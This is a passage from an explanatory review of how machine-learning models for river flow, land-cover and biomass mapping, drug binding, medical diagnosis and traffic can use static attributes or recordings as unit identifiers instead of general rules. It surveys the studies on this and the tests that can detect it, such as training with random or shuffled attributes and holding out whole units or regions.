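Changing one attribute by hand can also create a basin that is unlikely to exist in nature. Forest cover is related to rainfall, temperature, soil and elevation, and changing forest cover alone breaks those relationships. The forest-removal test changed three of the five vegetation attributes but not the two that describe how leaf area and green cover vary over the year. An altered basin could therefore have less foliage at its peak but the same seasonal variation, a combination that may not appear in the network's training data.

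A network can make poor predictions for such a basin even if it uses attributes as evidence throughout its training range. Wi and Steinschneider raise a similar concern about their own warming scenarios, which change temperature without changing related variables such as humidity and wind. They suggest using climate model output, in which these variables change together.

Smaller changes would help to separate extrapolation from the other explanations. A basin with 5% less forest is still very close to the real one, so if the five networks still disagreed about whether flow would rise or fall, extrapolation would be an unlikely cause. The cause could still be either the use of labels or the correlation between forest and climate. Another test would be to alter only basins for which the training data include a basin with less forest but similar rain, soil and slope.

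The expected answer may also be wrong. Reichert and colleagues warn that it depends on expert judgement, and that traditional models may repeat the experts' mistakes because they are built on the same knowledge. They therefore recommend comparing several kinds of model and retraining each on different data. If the direction of a model's response depends on which basins it was trained on, as it did for their LSTM, the model has a problem whether or not the experts are right.

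Real measurements would provide a firmer standard. *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2026) proposes extracting the same relationship from a model's output and from observed data, then comparing the two. The paper applies this to how rivers respond to rain. For forests, the equivalent would be to collect river flow records from before and after forest was cleared, and check whether the network predicts both the size and direction of the change.

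## Does the same thing happen outside hydrology?

Researchers in mapping, drug discovery and medicine have found models that score well on units seen in training and much worse on new ones. Their data have the same structure as the river data, with many observations from each unit and inputs that reveal which unit an observation came from. But in traffic forecasting, researchers have improved forecasts by deliberately giving models an identifier.

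The survey *Entity Aware Modelling* (2023) describes what such problems have in common. Each unit i has characteristics, z_i, that affect how it responds to drivers such as rain. A model trained on one unit alone would capture z_i in its weights, but a model trained on many units needs another source of information about z_i. Sometimes researchers can measure z_i directly, as with a basin's slope. When their measurements are incomplete, noisy or missing, the model has to infer z_i from the data.

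Any information about z_i can also serve as a label for the unit, and it can reach the model in three ways. Researchers may supply explicit attributes whose exact combination of values identifies the unit. A rich signal, such as a voice recording, may reveal the unit's identity even without a description of the speaker. Or researchers may assign each unit a code that initially serves only to tell units apart.

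| Prediction task | Unit | What reveals the unit | Type of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | Basin | Slope, climate, soil | Explicit attributes |
| Land cover | Patch of land | Coordinates, elevation | Explicit attributes |
| Forest biomass | Local area | Climate, terrain, satellite data | Explicit attributes |
| Whether a drug binds to a protein | Molecule | Chemical structure | Explicit attributes |
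| Parkinson's disease | Person | Voice or finger-tapping data | Leaked identity |
| Pneumonia | Hospital | Appearance of the X-ray | Leaked identity |
| Traffic flow | Road sensor | A code learned for each sensor | Deliberate code |

### Coordinates and elevation on maps

Ecologists can measure vegetation or soil at only some places. To map the rest, they train a model to predict the measurements from data that cover the whole area, such as satellite images and terrain maps. Measurements from the same site tend to be alike, so a model can do well at sites in its training data by recognising the site.

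Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*, tested a model that predicts air temperature at different places in Antarctica over time, a problem close to the river one. They scored it by R², which is 1 when predictions match observations perfectly. R² was 0.90 when they picked test measurements at random, so that the same places appeared in training, but only 0.24 at places they had left out of training.

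As with rivers, the drop alone doesn't show that the model had memorised the old places. Meyer and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing inputs. When they kept only the inputs that improved predictions at left-out places, R² there rose from 0.24 to 0.47. The same procedure raised it from 0.49 to 0.55 for soil moisture on a US farm. The model must have been relying on some of the removed inputs in ways that didn't carry over to new places. The size of the gain is less certain, because they chose the inputs with the same kind of test that they used for the final score.

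A second study shows which inputs can cause this problem. In *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) mapped land cover in and around a forest near Marburg, Germany. They outlined 364 patches of known type, such as beech, grassland or road, containing about 185,000 one-metre pixels. Their model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its 16 inputs included colours from an aerial photograph, elevation, latitude and longitude.

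They measured accuracy with kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect map. The next table compares three sets of inputs on randomly chosen pixels and on whole blocks of land left out of training.

| Inputs | Random pixels | Left-out blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Coordinates, elevation and slope direction | above 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Mostly colours, without coordinates or elevation | 0.87 | 0.56 |

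The model in the second row received no colours, yet it classified random pixels almost perfectly. It only had to identify which patch a pixel belonged to, because other pixels from that patch were in the training data. Identifying the patch was nearly useless in blocks left out of training. This is similar to a river model doing well with random numbers.

Latitude, longitude and elevation ranked as the most important inputs in the model with all 16, but removing them raised its score in left-out blocks by only 0.01, so the model must also have used the colours to learn a good deal that transferred to those blocks. An input can therefore be very important to a model's predictions at familiar sites but make little difference to its score elsewhere.

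The harm was easier to see on the map. The full model drew a straight border between forest and grassland where the photograph showed none. It put a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest ground and labelled parts of the lowest fields as water. The outlined patches cover only about 2.5% of the area, so a score based on them misses most such errors.

Meyer and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when they predicted how many layers of leaves the forest had. R² fell from 0.86 on random pixels to 0.58 on left-out clusters, and removing the coordinates, elevation and several other inputs raised it to 0.63. Memorisation doesn't explain the whole fall, because one cluster had denser leaves than any other, and when it was left out, the model had no examples of such high values.

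### A biomass map that worked only near its data

A model can also infer a site's location without coordinates. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, trained a random forest to predict the weight of living trees per hectare in central Africa. They used 28,225 squares of forest, each 1 km wide, with reference data from inventories of 11.8 million trees. The inputs described climate, terrain, soil and how the forest reflects light, but not location.

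On randomly chosen squares, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 19%. Ploton and colleagues then divided the squares into 44 areas and predicted each area with a model trained on the others. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26%, barely better than the 28% from predicting the average everywhere. They also tried removing all training squares within a certain distance of the test square. R² was around 0.15 when the nearest training data was about 50 km away, and close to zero beyond 100 km.

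Two checks suggest that location is the explanation. A model that received only coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The researchers could also use the climate, terrain and satellite inputs to predict a square's coordinates to within about 25 km. Biomass is similar over distances up to about 120 km, so this is close enough to predict a square's biomass from its neighbours. They tested only squares whose conditions stayed within the range of the training data, which makes extrapolation a less likely cause.

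The evidence for transferable knowledge is much weaker for African biomass than for rivers. Coordinates gave about half the benefit of the full set of attributes on unseen US basins, but all of it for biomass. This difference may be due more to the inputs than to the learning method. Satellite measurements of reflected light stop responding to biomass well below the level of a dense tropical forest, so there may have been little for a model to learn except location.

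Here each square has only one biomass value, so the label identifies an area instead of a single unit. That makes it useful for filling gaps between measured squares. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023), an overview of testing methods, notes that a random split may be good enough if the training data cover an area evenly and the model will be used only inside it. Ploton and colleagues argue that earlier biomass maps are probably no better than simple interpolation between measured points, and that the models behind them won't transfer to other regions or future conditions, but they don't claim that the maps are wrong.

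The same concern applies to other maps. A global map of soil nematode worms used 73 inputs and had an R² of 0.86 on randomly chosen data. Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 from coordinates alone. R-bloggers' *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (2026) introduces a new paper in which Meyer and ten co-authors argue that mapping can't simply reuse standard machine-learning practice.

### Molecules with a record of binding

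Many drugs work by attaching, or binding, to a protein. Chemists call a molecule that may do this a ligand, and they want to predict which ligands bind to which proteins before testing them in a laboratory. A model for this task usually receives the ligand's chemical structure and the protein's amino acid sequence, so each observation includes explicit descriptions of two units, the ligand and the protein.

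Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, examined DeepPurpose, a leading deep-learning model. Its training data covered 10,416 ligands and 1,391 proteins. About 92% of the ligands had only positive or only negative binding results, so a model that recognised a ligand could usually predict the result without using the protein.

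To see how well such guesses could perform, the researchers built a model that ignores structure and uses only the number of positive and negative results on record for each ligand and protein. They scored both models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Overall, both models scored 0.86. The next table splits the comparison by whether the molecules were in the training data.

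| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ligand, familiar protein | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Familiar ligand, new protein | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New ligand, new protein | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Chatterjee and colleagues also shuffled the chemical structures and protein sequences among the molecules, while each molecule kept its own binding results. Each structure or sequence was then only an arbitrary label, like the random numbers in the river and groundwater experiments. DeepPurpose's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

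They conclude that DeepPurpose ignores the structures. The tests on familiar molecules show only that it could have ignored them without losing much accuracy. On pairs of new molecules, DeepPurpose scored 0.61, while the model based on counts had no counts to use and scored 0.50. DeepPurpose may therefore have learned a little chemistry, although its score on these pairs varied by about 0.07 between training runs on different parts of the data.

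Their system, AI-Bind, makes the counts less informative by adding pairs that are unlikely to bind, so that each molecule has both positive and negative examples. It also learns to represent structures from millions of molecules, without needing their binding results. On new ligands and new proteins, its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose trained on the same rebalanced data.

The problem also occurs in models other than DeepPurpose, including those that predict a number rather than yes or no. Yang, Shen and Huang (2020), in *Predicting or Pretending*, studied a network that predicts how strongly a ligand binds from the three-dimensional structure of the ligand and protein together. The network performed about as well when they gave it only the ligand. Binding depends on how the two fit together, but the network could get its score without learning about the fit.

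### Recognising the patient

Medical sensors produce many recordings per person, and nobody has to add descriptors for the recordings to reveal whose they are. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the danger with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. It has four participants, each with ten recordings:

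| Person | Walking speed (m/s) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Healthy |
| B | 0.6 | Parkinson's |
| C | 0.4 | Healthy |
| D | 0.2 | Parkinson's |

If a model trains on nine of C's recordings and predicts the tenth, it can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 m/s is healthy, and so get every recording right. A model trained without C's recordings will probably classify C as having Parkinson's because of the slow walking, and it is likely to make the opposite mistake with B. Its accuracy on new people is roughly 50%, no better than chance.

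Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect in real phone data from 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. They trained a random forest to identify the activity from 2.56 seconds of movement. When the same people appeared in both the training and test data, the error was about 2%, even with only two people in the dataset. When the model was tested on new people, the error was 27% with two people in the dataset and 7% to 9% with all 30.

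Unlike in the walking-speed example, knowing who someone was didn't reveal the answer in this experiment, because each participant did all six activities. The model gained from having already seen how that person moved. This is closer to the river case, where a model can learn from a basin's identity how the basin responds, but not how much water it carries today. Learning how a particular person moves would also be a good strategy for a phone that adapts to its owner.

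The danger is greater in diagnosis because all of a person's recordings usually have the same label. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, using voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without. Each person made at least 100 recordings on a phone, and half of the data was used for training. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses among the people, so each person's recordings still shared a label, but the labels were no longer related to the disease.

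A classifier trained on the shuffled labels still had an average AUC of about 0.95. It can't have detected the disease, so it must have recognised the speakers. Training on the true diagnoses gave about the same score. Voices may well contain signs of Parkinson's disease, but there was little or no evidence that the classifier used them in this group. There was better evidence that it detected the disease in finger-tapping data from another group of 22, where the true diagnoses gave a clearly higher score than shuffled ones.

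Chaibub Neto and colleagues repeated the test with up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping, and the scores with shuffled labels fell. They say this is because more people are harder to tell apart. But the largest groups included people with as few as ten recordings, while everyone in the smallest groups had at least 100, so the classifier also had less data for learning to recognise each person. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

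Movement can identify a person, as a voice can. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021) describes a classifier meant to distinguish autistic from non-autistic children by how they moved. When the researchers trained it to identify the individual child instead, it was right every time.

Studies have often put data from the same people in both the training and test sets. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phone or wearable sensor data, and 28 of them split their data this way. Those papers reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% in the papers that tested on new people. The difference is in the expected direction, but some of it may arise because the papers studied different diseases.

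Little (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, accepts that this kind of confounding is important but argues that splitting the data by person, so that the model is tested on new people, does not fix it. The split changes how researchers measure the model, but the model can still learn to recognise the people in its training data.

### Recognising the hospital

The pneumonia model that Geirhos and colleagues used as an example of shortcut learning comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The units are hospital systems, and the training data came from only two. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the chest X-rays showed pneumonia, while at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% did. A third system, in Indiana, supplied X-rays for an outside test.

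Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Much of the combined score therefore came from identifying which hospital an X-ray was from. In the combined test, about 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861.

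A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the picture also identified it. In a sample of NIH X-rays, nearly three-quarters of the regions in an average picture were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

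Another network classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from a ward or the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model used in a single hospital can therefore have the same problem.

On the Indiana X-rays, the combined network scored 0.815, well below 0.931. The difference between hospitals had inflated the higher score, and that advantage disappeared in a test with only one hospital. Networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored even lower in Indiana, at 0.725 and 0.756, so the drop doesn't mean that combining the hospitals made the network worse at detecting pneumonia elsewhere. All three Indiana scores are rather uncertain because the data contained just 39 cases of pneumonia.

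To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues selected 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied how common pneumonia was at each, while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
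| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital didn't help predict the diagnosis, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the difference in rates grew, its score rose at the training hospitals and tended to fall in Indiana. This is good evidence that a network uses identity when identity predicts the answer. The decline in Indiana suggests that the shortcut also makes predictions somewhat worse at new hospitals, as an unfamiliar code does at a new well, but the scores there are too uncertain to confirm this.

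Chest X-ray models had a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that models which detected the disease accurately in X-rays from familiar sources did poorly on X-rays from new ones. They suggest that a model can pick up on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned.

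### Codes that researchers add on purpose

Traffic forecasters face the same problem that led hydrologists to use static attributes. Two road sensors can record nearly the same traffic over the past hour and quite different traffic over the next, but a model given only the past hour has to make the same prediction for both. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Identity*, solved this by including each sensor's identity in the model's input.

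They gave each sensor a learned code of 32 numbers, much like Shalev and colleagues' basin embeddings. They added similar codes for the time of day and day of the week. The network joins these codes to a summary of recent traffic and passes the result through a few simple layers. It has no information about the road, such as its speed limit or number of lanes.

Shao and colleagues tested this network on four traffic datasets, with 170 to 883 sensors each, and on one dataset of electricity use. It was the most accurate model at almost every forecast length. On a dataset of 307 sensors, for instance, its average error was 18.29, against 18.83 for the next best model. When they removed each type of code in turn on that dataset, accuracy fell most without the sensor codes.

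Most of the competing models were graph neural networks, which are much more complicated and pass information between related sensors. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that these networks do well mainly because they can tell sensors apart, whereas researchers had assumed it was because traffic on one road affects traffic on the next. A plain code also tells sensors apart, with far less computation. On the largest dataset, one pass through the training data took Shao and colleagues' network 14 seconds, compared with 828 seconds for one of the graph networks. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda reached a similar conclusion about their pooled groundwater model.

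In this setting the code isn't a shortcut, because the model is meant to forecast traffic at the sensors it was trained on, and the test measures exactly that. The traffic datasets also cover only two to six months, so the roads have little time to change between training and testing. Like the basin embeddings, the codes would be of little use for a new sensor, and an existing sensor's code could become outdated if, say, a new junction changed the traffic there.

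### How much identity gives away

Identifying the person can help a medical model much more than identifying the basin helps a hydrological one. A person in the Parkinson's data has the same diagnosis in every recording, so a model that recognises the person needs nothing else. A river's flow changes from day to day, so a model given only the basin's identity could do no better than predict that basin's mean flow, for an NSE of 0. River models score far higher, so they must have learned a great deal about how flow follows weather, and identity can only help them adjust that relationship to the basin.

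Hydrologists usually score each basin separately. If they scored all basins together, a model could do well just by predicting more flow for large rivers, as the X-ray network did by predicting pneumonia more often for the hospital that had more of it. Separate scoring removes this advantage, as it did for the two hospitals, but a model can still gain by memorising how a particular basin responds to rain.

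Attributes also identify a basin more reliably than voices or movements identify a person, because a basin's attributes never vary and recordings of a person always do. A larger dataset may therefore do less to prevent memorisation in river models than in medical ones. Degenne and colleagues used 3,044 basins, and random descriptors still worked well on basins the model had seen in training.

On the other hand, explicit attributes are easy to remove. Meyer and colleagues could leave out the coordinates and keep the colours. In a voice recording, the speaker's identity is mixed with the signs of disease, so nobody can simply delete the identity alone.

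River models could have the same problem as the medical models, since a year of daily weather may be enough to identify where a basin is. There is little sign of this so far. The river and groundwater networks trained on weather alone did about as well on new units as on those in the training data. Models that also receive past flow or groundwater levels may be more at risk, because those records reveal more about the unit.

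## How can one tell whether a model uses attributes as identifiers?

The most informative check is to train the same network with real attributes, with random numbers and with no attributes, then score each version on units from the training set and on new ones. This takes many training runs. Researchers can run checks that need less computation on the data alone or on a trained network, but most of these show only that the network could use attributes as identifiers, or that it depends on them in some way.

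### Before training: how distinct are the units?

The simplest check is to look for basins with identical attributes, but there will rarely be any. The 531 benchmark basins form 140,715 pairs. If each of 20 unrelated attributes were reduced to "high" or "low", any two basins would have about a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a code, so all 531 codes would probably still differ. Real attributes are correlated, but they are also precise decimals, which makes duplicates even less likely.

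If each basin's attributes are unique, a model can use them as identifiers, but their uniqueness doesn't show that it does. The model could instead learn a perfect general rule from the same attributes.

Training a classifier to name the basin from its static attributes is pointless, because the attributes are the same in training and testing, so the classifier should always succeed. The check is more useful for inputs that vary, such as weather, past flow or movement. Researchers train the classifier on some of the data from each basin or person and test it on the rest. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* began with this check, then tested whether recognising individual children had inflated the diagnostic score. If a classifier can name a basin from its weather, a river model without attributes might recognise basins too, and it would be a less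 reliable baseline for the tests below.

The distances between basins are more informative. Researchers rescale the attributes, calculate how similar each pair of basins is and find each basin's nearest neighbour. *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* (2026) compares basins in this way to choose training basins that resemble a target basin. The same calculation can show whether basins with similar attributes also respond alike, for example in how fast they drain.

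If basins with similar attributes respond alike, the attributes contain evidence that could carry over to new basins. If they respond no more alike than two random basins, the attributes provide little basis for a general rule, and any gain on seen basins probably comes from identifying them. However, this test may miss a few useful attributes if the measure of distance between basins gives equal weight to many irrelevant ones.

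### Seen gain and transfer gain

The main retraining test has four steps:

1. Choose the units to hold out, and use the same division for every version of the network.
2. Train one version with real attributes, one with the same number of random values per unit and one with no static inputs, keeping everything else the same.
3. Repeat each version with several sets of random starting weights.
4. Score every version on new dates for the training units, and on the held-out units.

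Two subtractions summarise the results:

Seen gain = score with static inputs − score without them, on seen units

Transfer gain = score with static inputs − score without them, on unseen units

These are not standard measures, and the gains below are simple arithmetic on published scores. The gains for wells use averages from the groundwater study by Heudorfer and colleagues, with the corrected scores for unseen wells. The gains for rivers use approximate medians from the 2025 study by Heudorfer and colleagues.

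| Units and static inputs | Seen gain | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wells, 18 environmental attributes | +0.087 | −0.021 |
| Wells, 18 random digits | +0.087 | −0.045 |
| Wells, 9 time-series features | +0.088 | +0.068 |
| Rivers, 27 CAMELS attributes | about +0.16 | about +0.05 |

The seen gain is almost the same for all three sets of inputs in the wells, so it can't show how the network uses them. The transfer gain differs clearly between them. Time-series features kept most of their benefit on new wells, while environmental attributes made predictions there slightly worse. Before the correction, the transfer gain for environmental attributes appeared to be −0.058, about the same as for random digits.

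On new wells, environmental attributes reduce accuracy about half as much as random digits do, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

If attributes improve predictions a lot for units seen in training but only a little for new ones, that points to identifier use, but poor attributes or too few training units can produce the same pattern. Even a network that had learned the full rule could not use what it had stored about individual units when tested on new ones. According to Little, splitting data by person can also break a basic assumption of such tests, that the training and test data come from the same distribution. The new units may differ from the training units. Comparing versions of the model with and without attributes on the same held-out units helps, because both face the same difference.

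### How large does a gain have to be?

Many of these gains are only a few hundredths, and chance can easily produce differences of that size. In *EvoBench*, retraining the same LSTM from different starting weights changed its overall NSE by about 0.01, but its NSE in dry basins by 0.03 to 0.04. A single run therefore can't establish a gain of 0.03 in dry basins.

Results also vary by chance with the choice of basins. For a question about attributes, the sample size is the number of basins, however many daily predictions or repeated scores each one has, and this is easy to get wrong. Heudorfer and colleagues (2025) used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. For the same gap, the test gives a smaller p-value when the sample is larger. Their network differed from the published benchmark by 0.047, which was not significant (p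 = 0.599). One comparison between CAMELS attributes and weather summaries had almost the same gap, 0.048, but a p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵³.

They resampled each basin's scores 100 times, and the tiny p-value is about what the test gives for 53,100 independent scores. For 531 basins, the p-value would be about 0.6. CAMELS attributes may still be slightly better than weather summaries, but the tiny p-value is not good evidence for that.

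Comparing the two versions basin by basin is more sensitive, because some basins are hard to predict for every version. To compare models, *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) calculates the difference in score for each basin, takes the median and estimates its uncertainty by resampling basins. The same method would suit seen gain and transfer gain.

### Shuffling descriptions between units

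Reassigning real attributes among basins is a closer control than using random numbers, because random numbers identify basins better than real attributes do. Each basin receives the complete attribute vector of another basin for every day in its own record, and the network is retrained. The values and their combinations stay realistic but no longer describe the right basin.

If shuffling the attributes among units hardly changes the score on seen units, a label is enough for that test. In the drug-binding study, shuffling the chemical structures and protein sequences among molecules barely affected accuracy. The coding error in the groundwater study accidentally shuffled the features of unseen wells, and correcting it improved results far more with time-series features than with environmental attributes.

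Chaibub Neto and colleagues developed a related permutation test for medical diagnosis, which they used on the Parkinson's data. It works as follows:

1. Divide each person's recordings between a training set and a test set.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all of one person's recordings still share a diagnosis.
3. Train a classifier on the shuffled diagnoses and score it on the test recordings, also with shuffled diagnoses.
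4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and compare the resulting scores with the score for the true diagnoses.

The average shuffled score measures how well a classifier can do just by recognising people. The share of shuffled scores that match or beat the true one is the p-value for testing whether the classifier has also learned something about the disease.

The test assumes that each person has only one diagnosis. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that it doesn't directly apply when a person's label changes between recordings, as with walking and sitting. A river's flow changes every day, and swapping whole flow records between basins would break the connection between flow and weather. Shuffling the attribute vectors instead avoids this problem.

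Training 1,000 river networks would take a lot of compute, but 19 shuffles are enough for a test at the 5% level, because if the correct pairing made no difference, it would rank first out of 20 only one time in 20. If the correct pairing does no better than the shuffled ones on seen basins, the network could still have also learned a general rule. Checking for one requires the unseen-unit test.

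### When a held-out basin has a near twin

An unseen-unit test can be too easy if a held-out basin closely resembles one in training. The clearest case is nested basins, where one gauge lies upstream of another on the same river. Suppose the upper gauge drains 900 square kilometres and the lower one drains those 900 plus another 100. The two basins have nearly the same weather, attributes and flow. If researchers divide the gauges into ten random groups, about nine in ten such pairs will be split between groups. When the lower gauge of a split pair is in the test, the network has already trained on the upper one and can do well by treating them as the same basin.

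Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, used four ways of dividing 5,680 gauges around the world:

| What they held out | Number of groups | What the network can't train on |
|---|---|---|
| Random gauges | 10 | The test gauge itself |
| Separate river systems | 8 | Gauges upstream or downstream of it |
| Climate zones | 13 | Basins in the same climate zone |
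| Continents | 6 | Basins on the same continent |

They also left at least a year between training and test dates, because the network reads a year of past weather for each prediction. Otherwise, the same weather could appear in both the training and test inputs.

With random gauges held out, their network outperformed GloFAS, an existing global flood forecasting system, at 70% of gauges for floods of a size expected every two years. With whole climate zones held out, the two systems were about equal on some measures of accuracy, though GloFAS had an advantage because some of its predictions were for gauges used to tune it. These results show how well the whole network transfers, but running the same four divisions without attributes would be needed to show how much the attributes contribute.

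Separating river systems doesn't remove every close match, because basins on opposite sides of a ridge can share rock and climate. *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves* (2020) therefore treats prediction in an ungauged region as a different task from prediction in a random ungauged basin, and considers tests on random basins an unsuitable benchmark for regional prediction.

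Medical researchers disagree about whether splitting the data by person solves a similar problem. Chaibub Neto and colleagues write that it automatically neutralises identity confounding. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), on large networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, argues that such a split can't rule out the confounding. Both can be right, because a stored memory of one person can't help with someone new, but traits that distinguish individuals may happen to correlate with the diagnosis in a particular group of people. Coordinates work somewhat like this for rivers, since they identify a basin but also help with unseen basins nearby.

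### What EvoBench measures

*EvoBench* is a benchmark designed to show where river models fail, as well as how accurate they are on average. It has data for about 9,000 US basins, but its test on unseen basins uses only the 162 with the most complete flow records. The test groups these into six clusters with similar attributes and holds out one cluster at a time. The table gives median NSE for four of the benchmark's models.

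| Model | Seen basins | Unseen clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 0.674 | 0.484 |
| Modified "entity-aware" LSTM | 0.633 | 0.529 |
| TSMixer, a general time-series network | 0.323 | 0.363 |
| HBV, a traditional model | 0.482 | 0.416 |

The modified LSTM was less accurate than the standard one on seen basins but more accurate on unseen ones. This could mean that it relies less on recognising basins, or that it copes better with attribute values unlike those in training, since holding out a cluster tests both. A small drop in accuracy from seen to unseen basins also proves little. TSMixer did slightly better on unseen clusters, but only because it was poor everywhere.

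*EvoBench* calls the drop in performance from seen to unseen basins the "spatial gap". This gap differs from transfer gain because the comparison doesn't include the networks without attributes. Testing each network without them would show whether the attributes helped or harmed it in the unseen clusters.

HBV, the traditional model, borrowed parameters from neighbouring basins to predict unseen ones, and it lost much less accuracy there than the standard LSTM. This suggests that other basins hold much of the information needed for prediction, although a simpler model also has less accuracy to lose.

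*EvoBench* uses similar reasoning for groups of basins where the networks do badly. If HBV succeeds there, the data must contain the necessary information. For example, the standard LSTM did worse than HBV on low flows in dry basins, so missing information can't fully explain that failure. The same check could help show whether the attributes are poor or the network fails to use good ones.

### Varying the number of training units

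Each basin gives a network only one example of how attributes relate to behaviour, so training on more basins should help it learn a general rule. Researchers can test this by keeping the held-out basins fixed and increasing the number of training basins. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) uses such a design. It sets aside 17 of 87 basins and trains on 3, 10, 20, 30, 50 or 70 of the rest, repeating the selection to measure how much the choice of basins matters.

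Researchers would train the model with and without attributes at each number of training basins, to separate the benefit of attributes from that of learning more about how flow follows weather. If adding attributes greatly improves predictions in the training basins but barely helps in unseen basins, even as the number of training basins grows, that would point to identifier use, though the attributes may also be too poor to help at any sample size. An improvement in unseen basins that grows with the number of training basins suggests that the model is learning something more general.

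However, a larger training set is also more likely to include a close match for each test basin. Adding basins only from distant regions would help separate the two explanations. If the transfer gain still rises, closer matches are probably not the cause.

### Keeping some units out of every decision

Researchers often try many versions of a network and keep the one that scores best on held-out units. Its score on those units will then be too high, even though it never trained on them. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 0.02. The best of the ten will score about 0.03 too high on average, which is more than half the transfer gain of 0.05 found for rivers. Choosing the attributes, network size or training length in this way can cause the same problem.

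*From hydrological laws to catchment models* keeps 10% of basins out of both training and model selection, separately for Great Britain, the United States and Australia. The 68 US basins are a random sample that covers different levels of snow and aridity. Because the sample is random, a test basin may still have close neighbours in the training set. Researchers who want to keep test basins out of model selection and also avoid close neighbours in training need to set aside whole regions until the final test.

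### Shuffling attributes in a finished network

Permutation importance requires no retraining. But shuffling one input at a time, as Heudorfer and colleagues did in their groundwater study, can make attributes look unimportant when several contain the same information.

Suppose a prediction depends on k identical copies of an attribute, and the network gives each copy a weight of w/k. Shuffling one copy replaces it with the value from an unrelated unit and adds a squared error of

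2 × (w/k)² × variance of the attribute

Shuffling all the copies together adds 2w² times the variance, so one copy seems to matter only 1/k² as much as the whole set. With nine copies, each seems to matter 1/81 as much, and the nine separate results add up to only a ninth of the true effect. Real attributes are not exact copies, but the nine climate attributes in CAMELS-US overlap a good deal.

Sensitivity rankings have a similar problem. In the example, each of the k copies would seem k times less important than the single attribute they replaced. Kratzert and colleagues found most of the eight soil attributes near the bottom of their ranking, but the eight may therefore matter more as a group than their individual ranks suggest.

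Joint permutation avoids this by moving the whole attribute vector from one unit to another. A large rise in error shows that the network relies on the attributes, but error would rise whether the network used them as evidence or as identifiers. A small rise suggests that the network makes little use of them in either way, at least for the units tested.

### Adding noise

Kratzert and colleagues added increasing noise to the basin attributes fed to a trained network. Its accuracy fell gradually, but a lookup table could produce the same curve of median accuracy.

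Plotting a separate curve for each basin would make the test more useful because it would reveal any sudden drops. It would also help to run the same test on a network trained with random numbers in place of attributes, since that network can use the numbers only as labels. If its accuracy declines just as gradually, a gradual decline is no evidence that a model has learned a general rule. Real attributes are less evenly spread than random numbers, so a moderate difference between the two curves would be hard to interpret.

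These tests measure how much a network depends on its attributes. Changing one attribute by hand, as in the forest-removal test, instead shows whether the network's response makes physical sense.

### Does the network use the identity it stores?

Researchers can also look for a unit's identity inside the network. They freeze the network, record its internal state on many days and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the unit from that state. They then test the probe on data from another period.

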